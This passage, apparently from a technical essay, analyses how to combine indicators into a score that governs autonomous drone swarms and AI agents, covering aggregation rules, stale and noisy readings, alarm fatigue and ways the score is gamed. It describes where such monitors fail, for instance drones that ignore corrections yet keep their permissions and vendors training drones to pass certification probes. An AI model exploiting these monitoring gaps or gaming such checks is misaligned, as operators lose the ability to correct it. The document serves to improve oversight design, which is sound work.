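| 0.3 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.1 | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0 | 0.83 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the arithmetic mean, a swarm that ignores every correction but does everything else perfectly scores 0.83 and continues normal operations. With twelve indicators, it would score 0.92. This is reason enough not to use an arithmetic mean to determine what drones may do.

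The geometric mean is the usual remedy, but it lowers the score surprisingly little until the failing indicator is very close to 0. With that indicator at 0.3, the swarm is still in normal operations. If the indicator is the share of the last ten corrections that the drones obeyed, one obeyed correction gives a score of 0.68, which means elevated monitoring, while none gives 0, which puts the swarm in the safe state.

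Statisticians who use geometric means often replace zeros for this reason. The United Nations Development Programme's Gender Inequality Index includes women's share of seats in parliament, and it counts countries with no women in parliament as having 0.1%. *Technical note 1. Calculating the Human Development Index* and its companion notes explain that this is partly because women there still have some political influence. The same substitution would be a mistake in a control score. A drone that obeys nothing would get 0.001 instead of 0 for obedience, and the swarm in the table would score 0.32, high enough that it would not enter the safe state.

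### The price of a year of life

UNDP's Human Development Index compares countries on life expectancy, education and income. Until 2010 it was the arithmetic mean of the three, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Critics objected that a loss in one dimension could be fully offset by an equal gain in another, so UNDP switched to the geometric mean. China, for example, scored 0.847 for life expectancy, 0.589 for education and 0.584 for income, which gives a geometric mean of 0.663 and an arithmetic mean of 0.673.

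UNDP found that the switch had only a moderate effect on countries' ranks. Their scores changed more. *Human Development Index Debate Round 2* (NYU DRI, 2010) isolates the effect of the new formula and finds a sizeable drop for countries with low scores, many of them in sub-Saharan Africa. Such a drop may not matter much in a ranking, but it would in a control score, because response bands depend on the score itself.

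The economist Martin Ravallion objected to something less visible. Any index that combines income with life expectancy puts a price on a year of life, namely the extra income that keeps the score constant when life expectancy falls by a year. UNDP's income scale is logarithmic and runs from $163 to $108,211, and its scale for life expectancy runs from 20 to 83.2 years. With these limits, the price of a year is approximately

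arithmetic mean: income × ln(108,211 ÷ 163) ÷ (83.2 − 20)

geometric mean: income × ln(income ÷ 163) ÷ (life expectancy − 20).

Under the first formula, the price of an extra year of life expectancy is about 10% of average income in every country. Under the second, the price depends on how far a country is above the bottom of each scale. In a country with an average income of $20,000 and a life expectancy of 80, switching to the second formula lowers the price from about $2,060 to $1,600. In one with an income of $200 and a life expectancy of 50, the price falls from about $21 to $1.36. An income of $200 is so close to the bottom of the scale that a few extra dollars raise the income indicator by a large percentage, and how much the geometric mean rises depends on the percentage change in each indicator.

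In *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, Ravallion (2011) calculated that the index valued an extra year of life at $0.51 in Zimbabwe, the poorest country in the data, and at about $9,000 in the richest countries. A policy that raised Zimbabwe's income by 52 cents per person and cut life expectancy by a year would therefore have raised its score. The index's switch from an arithmetic to a geometric mean lowered the value of a year in all but eight of 169 countries, though Ravallion notes that different limits would have softened the effect.

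Suppose a drone obeys 60% of corrections and last reported its status 14 minutes and 15 seconds ago, with a limit of 15 minutes. Its freshness, the share of the limit remaining, is 0.05. If the last report were 45 seconds more recent, freshness would double to 0.10, and the geometric mean of obedience and freshness would stay the same even if obedience halved to 30%. With the arithmetic mean, the fresher report would make up for a drop in obedience only from 60% to 55%. The geometric mean is most sensitive to the lowest indicator, so a small gain there can offset a large loss in another.

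The way indicators are combined also affects what people repair first. In a World Bank post, Ravallion (2011) asks whether UNDP really means to tell Zimbabwe that economic growth is its overwhelming issue, or whether this is an accident of how UNDP built its index. An operator trying to raise a geometric mean would similarly work on the lowest indicator, here the late report, and might leave the disobedience for later.

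Economists have not settled the argument. *The 'Troubling Tradeoffs' Paradox and a Resolution* agrees that the indices Ravallion prefers have more sensible trade-offs, but finds that the Human Development Index ranks countries more sensibly. In *On Human Development Indicators*, Fleurbaey (2019) defends a formula that rewards balance on the grounds that balanced development is important for societies as well as individuals. For control, the argument for balance is more practical, because a correction has to pass from the operator over a radio link to the drone, and a perfect link is useless if the operator is asleep.

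### When multiplying makes sense

A chain of this kind is the best case for the product. Suppose the operator notices a problem 90% of the time, the link delivers the order 95% of the time, the drone understands it 90% of the time and carries it out 80% of the time. If these steps fail independently of one another, the chance that a correction works is

0.90 × 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.62.

The result depends heavily on whether the steps fail independently. If the failures coincide as much as possible, for example because jamming causes nearly all of them, the chance that all four steps succeed is 0.80, the same as for the weakest step alone. If no two steps fail on the same occasion, the failure rates add and the chance is 1 − (0.10 + 0.05 + 0.10 + 0.20) = 0.55.

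Sahoo describes the minimum as a conservative rule, which it is compared with an average. But when every step in a chain must succeed, the minimum is the highest chance of overall success that the individual chances allow. A commander should therefore not read a score of 0.8 as an 80% chance that the next order will work.

Sahoo's six readings are not probabilities, since they include elapsed time and a remaining budget. They are also not independent. In the scenario, false sensor data lower epistemic alignment, and the drone with the most false evidence then resists the correction, so multiplying the six readings lowers the swarm's score twice for one cause. To use a product properly, a designer would have to replace the indicators with measured success rates for each step and estimate how often the steps fail together.

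### Multiplying ranks

Carmakers have long experience with a product that lacks such a basis. In failure mode and effects analysis, engineers list the ways a part or a process could fail and decide which to deal with first. They rate each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, for how often it occurs and for how hard it is to detect, then multiply:

risk priority number = severity × occurrence × detection.

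The ratings are ordinal, meaning they give an order but no distances. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but not necessarily twice as bad. Products of such ratings depend on how people happened to number the categories. Suppose observers rate drone A as "poor" at following orders and "good" at reporting its status, and drone B as "fair" at both. If poor, fair and good count as 1, 2 and 3, B scores higher, by 4 to 3. If they count as 1, 2 and 5, A scores higher, by 5 to 4, even though the observers' ratings are the same.

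Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, list further oddities, which they take from earlier engineering work. The scale runs from 1 to 1,000, but the products can take only 120 different values, leaving 88% of the scale empty. A failure rated 3, 8 and 8 scores 192, and so does one rated 8, 3 and 8. If severity, the first rating, rises by one point in both, the first score rises to 256 and the second only to 216, so the extra point counts for more on the less severe failure.

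The most serious problem is compensation. Barsalou (2022), in *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority*, compares a failure that threatens lives but is easy to detect with one that customers would hardly notice but that nobody would catch. Both have a risk priority number of 120. These are the first two rows below, and the others follow from the priority table that Barsalou reproduces:

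| Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Risk priority number | Action priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 2 | 120 | High |
| 2 | 6 | 10 | 120 | Low |
| 9 | 4 | 2 | 72 | High |
| 3 | 7 | 10 | 210 | Low |

The last column comes from a handbook that the American and German car industry associations published jointly in June 2019. AIAG (2019), the American association, announced that action priority tables would replace the risk priority number, and VDA QMC's *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2023) confirms this for the German side. Engineers now look up the combination of ratings in a table that emphasizes severity most, then occurrence, then detection. If the priority is high, they must act or justify in writing why they have not.

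To compare the two methods, Barsalou generated 10,000 random combinations of ratings and used a risk priority number of 100 as the limit for taking action. Of the 3,199 combinations with a high action priority, 249 fell below the limit, and of the 4,725 with a low priority, 625 reached it. Because the ratings were random, these counts don't show how often the methods disagree in a factory. Quality Digest (2020) notes that the old approach also required attention to any severity of 9 or 10, whatever the product of the ratings. This veto suggests that practitioners did not trust the product for the most severe failures.

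A table avoids arithmetic on ranks and lets the people who write it judge each case separately, but it grows quickly. The car industry's table covers three ratings and has 75 cells in Barsalou's version. Sahoo's six indicators, with five levels each, would need 15,625. A table also contains value judgements, as weights do, but they are easier to find because anyone can look up a combination and disagree with the entry.

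Some of Sahoo's inputs are also closer to ranks than to measurements. Somebody has to rate an action's irreversibility at 0.3, and two such actions may not do as much lasting damage as one rated 0.6. The software adds these values before applying any of the four aggregation rules, so changing the rule would not solve this problem.

### What the minimum leaves out

The minimum works best with ordinal ratings. If drone A's lowest rating is "poor" and drone B's is "fair", B scores higher however the observers number the categories. A threshold on the minimum is also easy to interpret, because a swarm that scores at least 0.6 overall scores at least 0.6 on every indicator.

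This works only if a score of 0.6 is equally worrying on every indicator, so the limits used for normalisation are critical. At the start of the scenario, a confidence gap of 0.05 gives an epistemic alignment of 0.95, which implies that the largest tolerated gap is 1, the maximum possible. At minute 28, when the gap is 0.42, a stricter limit of 0.6 would give an epistemic alignment of 1 − 0.42/0.6 = 0.30 instead of 0.58. If the overall score were the minimum of the indicators, the swarm would drop from restricted to minimal autonomy. The arithmetic mean would fall only from 0.78 to 0.73, and the swarm would stay under elevated monitoring.

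The failed order at minute 28 did not affect the score, because only the lowest indicator counts. This also distorts the commander's choice of what to repair. Suppose a belief reset would raise epistemic alignment to 0.82 and a new order would raise correction impact to 0.88, the values Sahoo gives for minute 33, while the other readings stay as they are:

| Repair | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Product | Minimum |
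|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.20 | 0.58 |
| Corrections only | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.26 | 0.58 |
| Beliefs only | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.28 | 0.67 |
| Both | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.37 | 0.71 |

With the minimum, a commander who gets the drone to obey again sees no improvement in the score. If that repair takes ten minutes and the reset takes one, the score gives the commander no reason to start with the repair. Ravallion's objection to the geometric mean applies even more strongly to the minimum, because while epistemic alignment is 0.58, correction impact could fall from 0.67 to 0.58 without changing the score.

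The means have the opposite fault, because either repair alone returns the swarm to normal operations (the geometric mean after the first is just above 0.80). After a belief reset, the drones would regain all their permissions while one of them was still mostly ignoring its order. This mistake is more dangerous than the minimum's failure to reflect other repairs. A commander can find those repairs in the six separate readings on Sahoo's dashboard, but nothing on the dashboard compensates for permissions that the software has restored too early.

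### Between the average and the minimum

A designer doesn't have to choose one extreme. The power mean includes most of these rules as special cases:

M(p) = ((x₁^p + x₂^p + … + xₙ^p) ÷ n)^(1/p).

With p = 1 it is the arithmetic mean, and as p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean. The lower p is, the more the low readings count, until the result approaches the minimum:

| p | Name | River scenario, minute 28 | One indicator at 0.3, five at 1 |
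|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Arithmetic mean | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Near 0 | Geometric mean | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| −1 | Harmonic mean | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| −5 | | 0.71 | 0.43 |
| −10 | | 0.67 | 0.36 |
| −∞ | Minimum | 0.58 | 0.30 |

The geometric mean gives a higher score to the swarm with one severe weakness, while the harmonic mean gives a higher score to the swarm with several mild ones. Choosing p therefore means deciding how many mild weaknesses are as bad as a severe one. It also means choosing new bands, because with Sahoo's limits the swarm at minute 28 would lose no permissions unless p were below about −53.

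UNDP's Gender Inequality Index uses the harmonic mean to combine the results for women and men. For Brazil, these were 0.115 and 0.820, which give a harmonic mean of 0.20 and an arithmetic mean of 0.47. The harmonic mean also suits a drone swarm, where one member's success should not hide another's failure. If seven drones obey fully and the eighth has a correction ratio of 0.4, the harmonic mean is 0.84 and the arithmetic mean is 0.93. Even 0.84 is too high if the drones are armed.

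A penalty for imbalance is easier to explain to an operator than a power of −10. UNDP measures inequality between people as 1 − g/µ, where g is the geometric mean and µ the arithmetic mean. For the six readings at minute 28 this is only 0.017, so the geometric mean amounts to the arithmetic mean with a penalty of less than 2%. A designer can set a heavier penalty directly:

score = mean − k × (mean − minimum).

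This is the arithmetic mean when k = 0 and the minimum when k = 1. With k = 0.5, the swarm at minute 28 scores 0.68, and every repair raises the score. But a swarm that ignores all corrections and is otherwise perfect scores 0.42, which is still high enough to allow it reversible actions.

In a swarm, the order of the calculations also matters. Suppose one drone scores 1 for obedience and 0.4 for fresh reports, and another has the reverse. Averaging each indicator across the drones first gives 0.7 for both indicators, so the minimum is 0.7. Taking each drone's minimum first gives 0.4 for both drones, so the average is 0.4. The second order is better for control, because the operator has to correct individual drones and neither of these is in good condition. Using geometric means at both stages gives 0.63 in either order, but it would also give 0.63 if one drone had both weaknesses and the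 other had none. UNDP acknowledges this limitation in its inequality-adjusted index.

The right rule depends on what the operator or designer wants to know. An arithmetic mean is adequate for checking whether a fleet has improved since last year, if no permissions depend on it. A geometric mean suits comparisons between designs when balance matters and no indicator is close to 0. The product gives the chance that an order sent now will take effect, if the inputs are success rates and the steps fail independently. The minimum suits Sahoo's software, which has to determine whether any part of control is too weak for the drones to continue.

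The rules in between are most useful for setting priorities. Suppose a commander has two swarms, each with a minimum of 0.58. The first has the readings from minute 28, and the second has its other five indicators at 1. Both belong in the restricted band. With k = 0.5 they score 0.68 and 0.76, so the commander should attend to the first swarm before the second.

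## Running a score in real time: delay, noise and thresholds

A commander who uses scores to decide which swarm to attend to first needs scores that reflect each swarm's current state. A score cannot be more current than the readings used to calculate it, whatever the aggregation rule.

### From a failed order to a restriction

Suppose a drone stops obeying corrections. The governance software sends it a probe every five minutes and treats it as unresponsive after two failed probes in a row. In this invented example, five things have to happen before the drone loses any permissions:

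| Step | What has to happen | Average delay | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | The next probe goes out | 2.5 min | 5 min |
| Estimation | A second probe also fails, and the software waits 30 seconds to judge it | 5.5 min | 5.5 min |
| Combination | The software recalculates the score, as it does every second | 0.5 s | 1 s |
| Threshold | The score stays below the limit for 20 seconds | 20 s | 20 s |
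| Response | The restriction reaches the drone, which finishes its current action | 10 s | 60 s |

The drone keeps its permissions for eight and a half minutes on average and almost twelve at worst. The commander sees a new score every second during that time, so recalculating it more often would shorten the delay by less than a second. Sending a probe every minute would shorten it by six minutes.

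Sahoo's indicators also differ greatly in age. The irreversibility budget changes with every action. The correction indicator may date from the last order or probe, and the commander's side of epistemic alignment may date from the last time the commander stated a confidence level. Interpretive alignment may come from a test weeks before the mission. Some useful quantities have no live reading. Damacharla and colleagues concluded in 2018 that nobody could yet measure situation awareness in real time, and that decision accuracy was available only after a mission. They listed stress, fatigue and various response times as real-time metrics, so a designer who wants only fresh inputs will tend to choose these.

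### Old readings and missing readings

In communications engineering, the "age of information" is the time since the newest available reading was taken. A drone's position report that spends 4 seconds in transit is therefore already 4 seconds old when it arrives. *Age of Information* (Yates, Sun and colleagues, 2020) surveys the methods for calculating this age.

Having the drones report as often as possible doesn't necessarily help. *The Age of Information* (2016) explains that messages can pile up in the communication system and arrive late. Suppose a link takes one second on average to send a message, and both the sending times and the gaps between messages vary randomly. In the standard model of such a queue, the average age in seconds is

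1 + 1/ρ + ρ² ÷ (1 − ρ),

where ρ is the share of the link's capacity in use. The average age is 11 seconds at 10% of capacity, 3.5 seconds at 50% and 10.2 seconds at 90%. A drone with a crowded link should send its newest report first and drop the older ones.

Average age also hides long gaps between readings. *Overage and Staleness Metrics for Status Update Systems* (2021) therefore proposes measuring how far the age exceeds a set limit, averaged over time. With a limit of 20 seconds, a link whose readings are always between 5 and 15 seconds old has an overage of zero. A link that is usually faster but sometimes delivers nothing for a minute has a positive overage, even if its average age is the same.

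A reading's age does not show whether it is still correct. A ten-minute-old report on a hovering drone may be accurate. Sahoo's synchronisation indicator is still 0.85 at minute 23, when three drones have just accepted false data and the commander's picture of them is now wrong. *How Far Back in Time a Digital Twin Reflects the State* (2026) discusses an alternative, the "age of incorrect information", which measures how long an estimate has been wrong. Calculating it requires knowing the true state, so it is more useful in a simulation or an investigation than during a mission.

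The software needs a rule for when a reading doesn't arrive. If the score is the lowest of the indicators, leaving out the missing one is dangerous because doing so can never lower the score. Suppose the commander is too busy at minute 28 to state a confidence level, so epistemic alignment can't be computed. The lowest of the remaining indicators is 0.67, and the drones keep their permissions. They also keep them if the software reuses the epistemic alignment value from minute 23, which gives a score of 0.64. The actual reading would have given 0.58, and the drones would have lost their permissions.

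Hospital monitors have a similar weakness. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) describes a monitor that at first shows only a silent message when the heart signal is noisy. If the noise continues, the monitor stops checking for abnormal heart rhythms, including lethal ones. It sounds a warning when this happens, but staff have to notice it among all the others.

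A better rule gives every reading an expiry time. The software uses the reading and displays its age until that time, then marks the indicator as unknown and limits the drone to reversible actions. Sahoo already has such a rule for synchronisation. If the commander misses a checkpoint or cannot confirm the briefing, the drone may take only reversible actions until synchronisation is restored. Extending this rule to the other indicators would make sense because readings often go missing for the same reasons that people lose control, such as jamming or an overloaded operator.

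### A minimum of noisy readings is too low

Fresh readings still contain errors. Suppose all six indicators truly stand at 0.85, and each reading has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.05. Some readings will be too high and others too low, and the minimum always picks the lowest. For six such readings, the lowest is on average 1.27 standard deviations below the true value:

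0.85 − 1.27 × 0.05 = 0.79.

The swarm belongs in normal operations, which requires a score above 0.8, but its average score falls in the range for elevated monitoring. About 65% of individual scores are below 0.8. All six indicators would have to be at about 0.95 to reduce that share to 1%. Adding indicators makes the bias worse, and with twelve the average score would be 0.77.

The bias is largest when the indicators are close together, as they tend to be when nothing is wrong. At minute 28 of the river scenario, epistemic alignment is clearly the lowest indicator, so the same noise would lower the average score by less than 0.01. Shared errors also reduce the bias. If one faulty sensor shifted all six readings equally, their minimum would shift by exactly that amount.

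Averaging reduces the bias in the score only if the software averages the readings of each indicator before taking the minimum. With four independent readings of each indicator, this halves the error in each indicator and gives an average score of 0.82. If the software instead takes the minimum four times and averages the results, the average is still 0.79, because each minimum is biased.

### What 32 obeyed probes can establish

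Probes have a different statistical problem, which is that there are too few of them. If a drone gets one every 15 minutes and obeys them all, an eight-hour mission produces 32 successes. Suppose the drone refuses each probe independently with probability p. The chance of seeing no refusals is (1 − p)³², and the 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/32) = 0.089.

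The drone could therefore refuse almost 9% of such orders and still have a 5% chance of obeying all 32 probes. Lowering this upper bound to 1% would take 299 probes without a refusal, or about 75 hours at this rate. One refusal among the 32 would raise the bound to 14%. These bounds apply only to corrections that resemble the probes, not to an order to abandon a target.

Pooling the results makes the record look stronger than it is. If the 32 probes were split evenly among eight drones, four each, the 9% would be a bound on the average refusal rate across the swarm. For any single drone with four successes, the bound is 53%. Sahoo's swarm coherence indicator uses even less data, because it takes only each drone's latest probe.

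Old probes are also poor evidence about a drone whose behaviour has changed. If the drone starts refusing one probe in five, the software needs to send five probes on average to detect the first refusal. At one probe every 15 minutes, that takes over an hour.

### Checkpoints that lower the score by themselves

Sahoo's drones have a synchronisation checkpoint every 15 minutes. The freshness indicator falls from 1 to 0 over the longest tolerated time. For the indicator to stay above 0.8 between checkpoints, that time must exceed 15 ÷ 0.2 = 75 minutes.

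The paper doesn't give this limit, but it can be inferred. If the commander confirmed the checkpoint at minute 15, the last synchronisation was 8 minutes old at minute 23, so the reading of 0.85 implies a limit of 8 ÷ 0.15 ≈ 53 minutes. The indicator would then fall to 0.8 after 10 minutes and 40 seconds and to 0.72 by the next checkpoint. The swarm would leave normal operations for the last four minutes of every cycle, even if nothing was wrong. If there was no synchronisation in between, the reading of 0.80 at minute 28 implies a limit of 65 minutes, which is still too short.

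More frequent checkpoints would keep the indicator high, but they take the commander's time. If confirming each drone's briefing takes a minute, eight drones occupy the commander for 8 of every 15 minutes with checkpoints every 15 minutes, and 8 of every 10 with checkpoints every 10 minutes. Elevated monitoring requires more checkpoints and probes, so a fall in the score can create work that makes the commander late for the next checkpoint, which lowers the score again.

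The rule on missed checkpoints makes the freshness indicator largely unnecessary. The rule restricts the drones as soon as a checkpoint fails at minute 15, whereas the indicator, with a limit of 53 minutes, would not restrict them until minute 21. A designer could keep the rule and remove freshness from the minimum.

### Smoothing, hysteresis and accumulated evidence

To keep a noisy score from jumping between bands, designers often smooth the readings. A common method gives the newest reading a fixed share of the result:

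smoothed value = a × new reading + (1 − a) × previous smoothed value.

With a = 0.2, smoothing cuts the standard deviation of independent errors to a third. But if an indicator drops from 0.9 to 0.3, its smoothed value doesn't fall below 0.6 until the fourth reading. This delay may be acceptable with a reading every second, but with a probe every 15 minutes it could leave a drone that is not following commands unrestricted for an hour.

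Hysteresis means using different thresholds for entering and leaving a band. A thermostat does this when it turns the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21. Sahoo's bands use the same thresholds in both directions. If the true score is 0.60 and each second's measurement has an independent error, half the measurements fall below the threshold, and the drones lose or regain permissions about 30 times a minute. If they lost permissions below 0.60 and regained them only above 0.70, errors with a standard deviation of 0.03 would restore permissions about once every 39 minutes. Requiring the score to stay above 0.70 for a full minute would practically prevent this.

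A higher threshold for release slows the return to work after a real recovery. In the river scenario, the score of 0.71 at minute 33 would be just enough to lift the restriction. With a threshold of 0.75, the drones might have to wait until minute 45, when the score is 0.86. The longer wait is probably worth it for armed drones.

Neither method is good at finding a small, lasting decline. Factory engineers use a cumulative sum, or CUSUM, for this. Suppose an indicator normally stands at 0.85 and the designer wants to detect a fall to 0.80. The software compares each reading with the halfway point, 0.825, and adds up the shortfalls:

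sum = previous sum + 0.825 − new reading, but never below 0.

Readings of 0.80, 0.78, 0.83 and 0.79 produce sums of 0.025, 0.070, 0.065 and 0.100. None of these readings is alarming by itself, but together they suggest a decline. The software raises an alarm when the sum exceeds a limit. With errors that have a standard deviation of 0.05, the approximate performance is:

| Alarm rule | Readings between false alarms | Readings to detect a fall to 0.80 | Readings to detect a fall to 0.70 |
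|---|---|---|---|
| One reading below 0.70 | 740 | 44 | 2.0 |
| Sum above 0.20 | 340 | 8 | 2.2 |
| Sum above 0.25 | 930 | 10 | 2.6 |

The sum with a limit of 0.25 detects the small fall four times as fast as the single-reading rule, with fewer false alarms. For a large fall, the single-reading rule is slightly faster, so a designer might run both. Lowering the sum's limit to 0.20 shortens the delay by two readings but makes false alarms almost three times as frequent.

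Eight drones with six indicators each produce 48 streams of readings. At one reading a minute per stream, even the limit of 0.25 gives about three false alarms an hour, or 25 in an eight-hour shift. If there is one real failure per shift, only about 4% of the alarms are genuine.

### What frequent alarms do to people

False alarms have been common in intensive care units for years. Drew and colleagues recorded every monitor alarm for 461 adults in five units over 31 days and counted 2,558,760. Nurse scientists checked 12,671 alarms that signalled abnormal heart rhythms and found that 88.8% were false. Even among 168 correct alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast rhythm, 93% were for episodes too short to need treatment. *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets That Enhances Alarms* summarises an international standard for medical alarms, which uses the term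 "actionable" for an alarm that calls for an intervention within a certain time. The same criterion would suit a control score, because an alert that requires no action from the commander only distracts them.

"Alarm fatigue" is the tendency to respond late, or not at all, after many alarms that needed no action. Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015), in *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*, looked for it by filming 36 nurses at a children's hospital for 210 hours. They measured how long nurses took to check on a patient when a potentially critical alarm sounded and no clinician was in the room. They then grouped the alarms by how many non-actionable ones the same patient had had in the previous two hours:

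| Non-actionable alarms in two hours | Intensive care: median response | Intensive care: 90% answered within | Ward: median response | Ward: 90% answered within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 1.6 min | 18.6 min | 9.8 min | 25.0 min |
| 30–79 | 6.3 min | 22.5 min | 11.6 min | 44.6 min |
| 80 or more | 16.0 min | 32.0 min | 8.3 min | 63.8 min |

In intensive care, the median response time rose tenfold, though the top group contained only 27 alarms. On the ward, the median hardly changed, but the slowest responses became much slower. The study was observational, and its sample was too small to adjust for workload or how ill the patients were. Nurses may have been slower because they were busy, or because they had reasonably concluded that a particular patient's monitor was unreliable.

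A later study of 38 nurses at Children's Hospital of Philadelphia suggests that nurses distinguish between alarms. HealthDay reports that half of all responses took 10.4 minutes or more, but nurses answered the 50 critical alarms in about a minute on average. Response times also rose by 15% for each hour of a shift, according to HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms*. If that increase compounds, nurses take about three times as long after eight hours. If a control score used the same alert for a late briefing and a refused order to hold fire, commanders could not prioritize the serious alerts as these nurses did.

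The number of alarms may matter more than the amount of work. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, analysed over a million electronic reminders to 112 primary care clinicians, for instance to offer a vaccine. For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder. Repeated reminders about the same patient also lowered acceptance. The number of patients had no clear effect, and clinicians did not become less responsive to newly introduced reminders over time. If the same is true of drone commanders, cutting duplicate alerts would help more than lightening the mission schedule. However, acceptance is an imperfect measure of good judgement because some reminders should be dismissed.

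Users of AI agents also get tired of prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that in 80 of them the user had turned on automatic approval, sometimes to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. The reports cover only cases that went wrong, so they don't show how risky automatic approval is overall. Prompts offer limited protection even when people answer them. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants in the human-in-the-loop group approved 96 of 238 actions that went beyond what the task required.

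A more sensitive score can therefore make a system less safe. Suppose one version detects 95% of control failures but raises so many false alarms that the commander acts on only half its alerts. Another detects 80%, and the commander acts on 80% of its alerts. The first leads to action in 48% of failures and the second in 64%. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by modelling reviewers who tire as an AI agent's safeguards refer more decisions to them. Both are models, not experiments on people, and the strength of the effect in practice remains unclear. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* notes that even hospitals have no agreed way to measure alarm fatigue.

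A short delay can remove many useless alarms. Masabo, Waswa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds*, recorded 565,413 alarms from 49 newborns in Kenya, and 87% lasted 30 seconds or less. They recommend longer delays and cite earlier work in which a 15-second delay cut alarms by 70%. They did not test a delay themselves or check how many of the short alarms mattered. For control, the acceptable delay depends on the time left to act. In the earlier example, the drone was 40 seconds from a border with 3 seconds to spare, so a 15-second delay would have let it cross.

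### When a restriction is the greater danger

Software that restricts a drone automatically doesn't depend on a tired commander, but it may act at the wrong moment. A drone told to hold position while crossing another aircraft's path could cause a collision. Eight drones returning to base at once could get in each other's way. "Power down", one of Sahoo's safe states, is safe only when the drone is on the ground. An AI agent that loses its permissions halfway through moving a database may leave the records in a worse state than if it had finished or never started.

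Some restrictions also depend on whatever caused the score to fall. When the score is between 0.2 and 0.4, Sahoo's drones need explicit approval for every action. That approval can't reach them if the radio link is down, and if the commander is overloaded, eight drones have to wait for decisions from someone who is already too busy.

Whether to restrict a drone depends on the cost of stopping as well as on the evidence that control has failed. If p is the probability that people have lost control, L the harm that a restriction would then prevent, and R the harm that the restriction itself causes, the drone should stop when

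p × L > R.

If L is 50 and stopping in open airspace does 1 unit of harm, the software should restrict the drone once p exceeds 2%. If stopping during a landing does 20 units of harm, the software should wait until p exceeds 40%. With a fixed limit of 0.6 on the score, the software would restrict the drone at the same score in both situations.

Designers can do better by deciding in advance how each manoeuvre should end. A drone that is landing might finish and then wait, while one approaching a target might turn away immediately. The database agent could undo its changes before it loses access. Designers might also let a commander postpone a restriction, but only for a fixed time and never a restriction on releasing a weapon.

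## How a control score is gamed

Gaming a control score means changing it without a matching change in human control. People have a reason to do this once a system's permissions depend on the score. A developer wants a high score to pass certification, a commander wants one to keep the drones operating, and an adversary wants a low one to restrict them. A score can also stop reflecting human control without anyone intending it.

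### Goodhart's law and its variants

Goodhart's law comes from a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, in which the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

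The regressional variant of Goodhart's law requires only an imperfect measure. Anyone who picks the drone with the highest control score is selecting partly for good control and partly for measurement errors that happened to raise the score.

In the extremal variant, optimisation pushes a system outside the range in which anyone has checked the measure. Suppose drones that act on a correction within 5 seconds are under better control than drones that take 20. A developer who keeps cutting the delay may end up with a drone that acts before the operator can cancel a mistyped order. The drone then scores best on this indicator, but the operator has less control over it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this variant as harder to anticipate than the regressional one because the system's behaviour changes sharply.

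The causal variant occurs when someone acts on the measure, or one of its inputs, and breaks its link to the goal. Attentive commanders may confirm checkpoints promptly, so prompt confirmation correlates with attention in past records. If headquarters then orders everyone to confirm within 30 seconds, confirmations become faster but attention may not improve. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a planner who uses a model of wind speed to site windmills. If the planner builds enough of them, the windmills change the wind and the model no longer applies.

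The adversarial variant involves someone whose goals differ from those of the person who set the measure. It includes badly designed rewards, such as the bounty British officials in India supposedly paid for dead cobras, which led people to breed cobras. A bonus for every drone error an operator catches would similarly reward operators for letting small errors happen.

### The best of ten

The size of the regressional effect is easy to calculate. Suppose a vendor has ten versions of its drone software. Their true level of control averages 0.70, with a standard deviation of 0.05. A test adds an independent error that also has a standard deviation of 0.05, and both are normally distributed. The scores then have a standard deviation of √(0.05² + 0.05²) = 0.071. The highest of ten such scores is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean:

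0.70 + 1.54 × 0.071 = 0.81.

The share of this advantage that reflects real control is

variance of control ÷ (variance of control + variance of error) = 0.0025 ÷ 0.0050 = 0.5.

Half of the apparent advantage is therefore error, and the version the vendor submits has a true level of about 0.75. On Sahoo's scale, its score puts it in normal operations, but its true level calls for elevated monitoring. The vendor has reported a genuine test result and may not know the score is too high.

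Testing more versions doesn't change the share of error. The best of 100 versions has an average score of 0.88 and an average true level of 0.79. Measuring each version four times and averaging the results reduces the share of error from a half to a fifth.

*Embedded Agency* calls this variant the easiest to beat, since a statistician can correct for it. A certifier would move the winning score halfway toward the average of 0.70. But this requires knowing the average and both variances, and a vendor that submits only its winner reveals none of them. Testing the winner again is simpler. The second test's error is as likely to be negative as positive, so the new score will average 0.75.

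Occasional large errors are more dangerous. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if extreme errors are common enough compared with extreme values of the goal, the measure and the goal can be negatively correlated among the top scores. Suppose one software version in twenty has a logging fault that records every order as obeyed and gives that version a perfect score. There is a 40% chance that at least one of the ten versions has this fault, and if so, a faulty version scores highest. Its true level of control is 0.70 on average, no better than a version picked at random.

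### Developers and certification tests

A developer can also improve the score on purpose, for example by training its drones on the standardised corrections in Sahoo's certification test until they pass. The drones' response to other orders might not improve. This prediction is plausible because a developer that fails the test can lose the contract.

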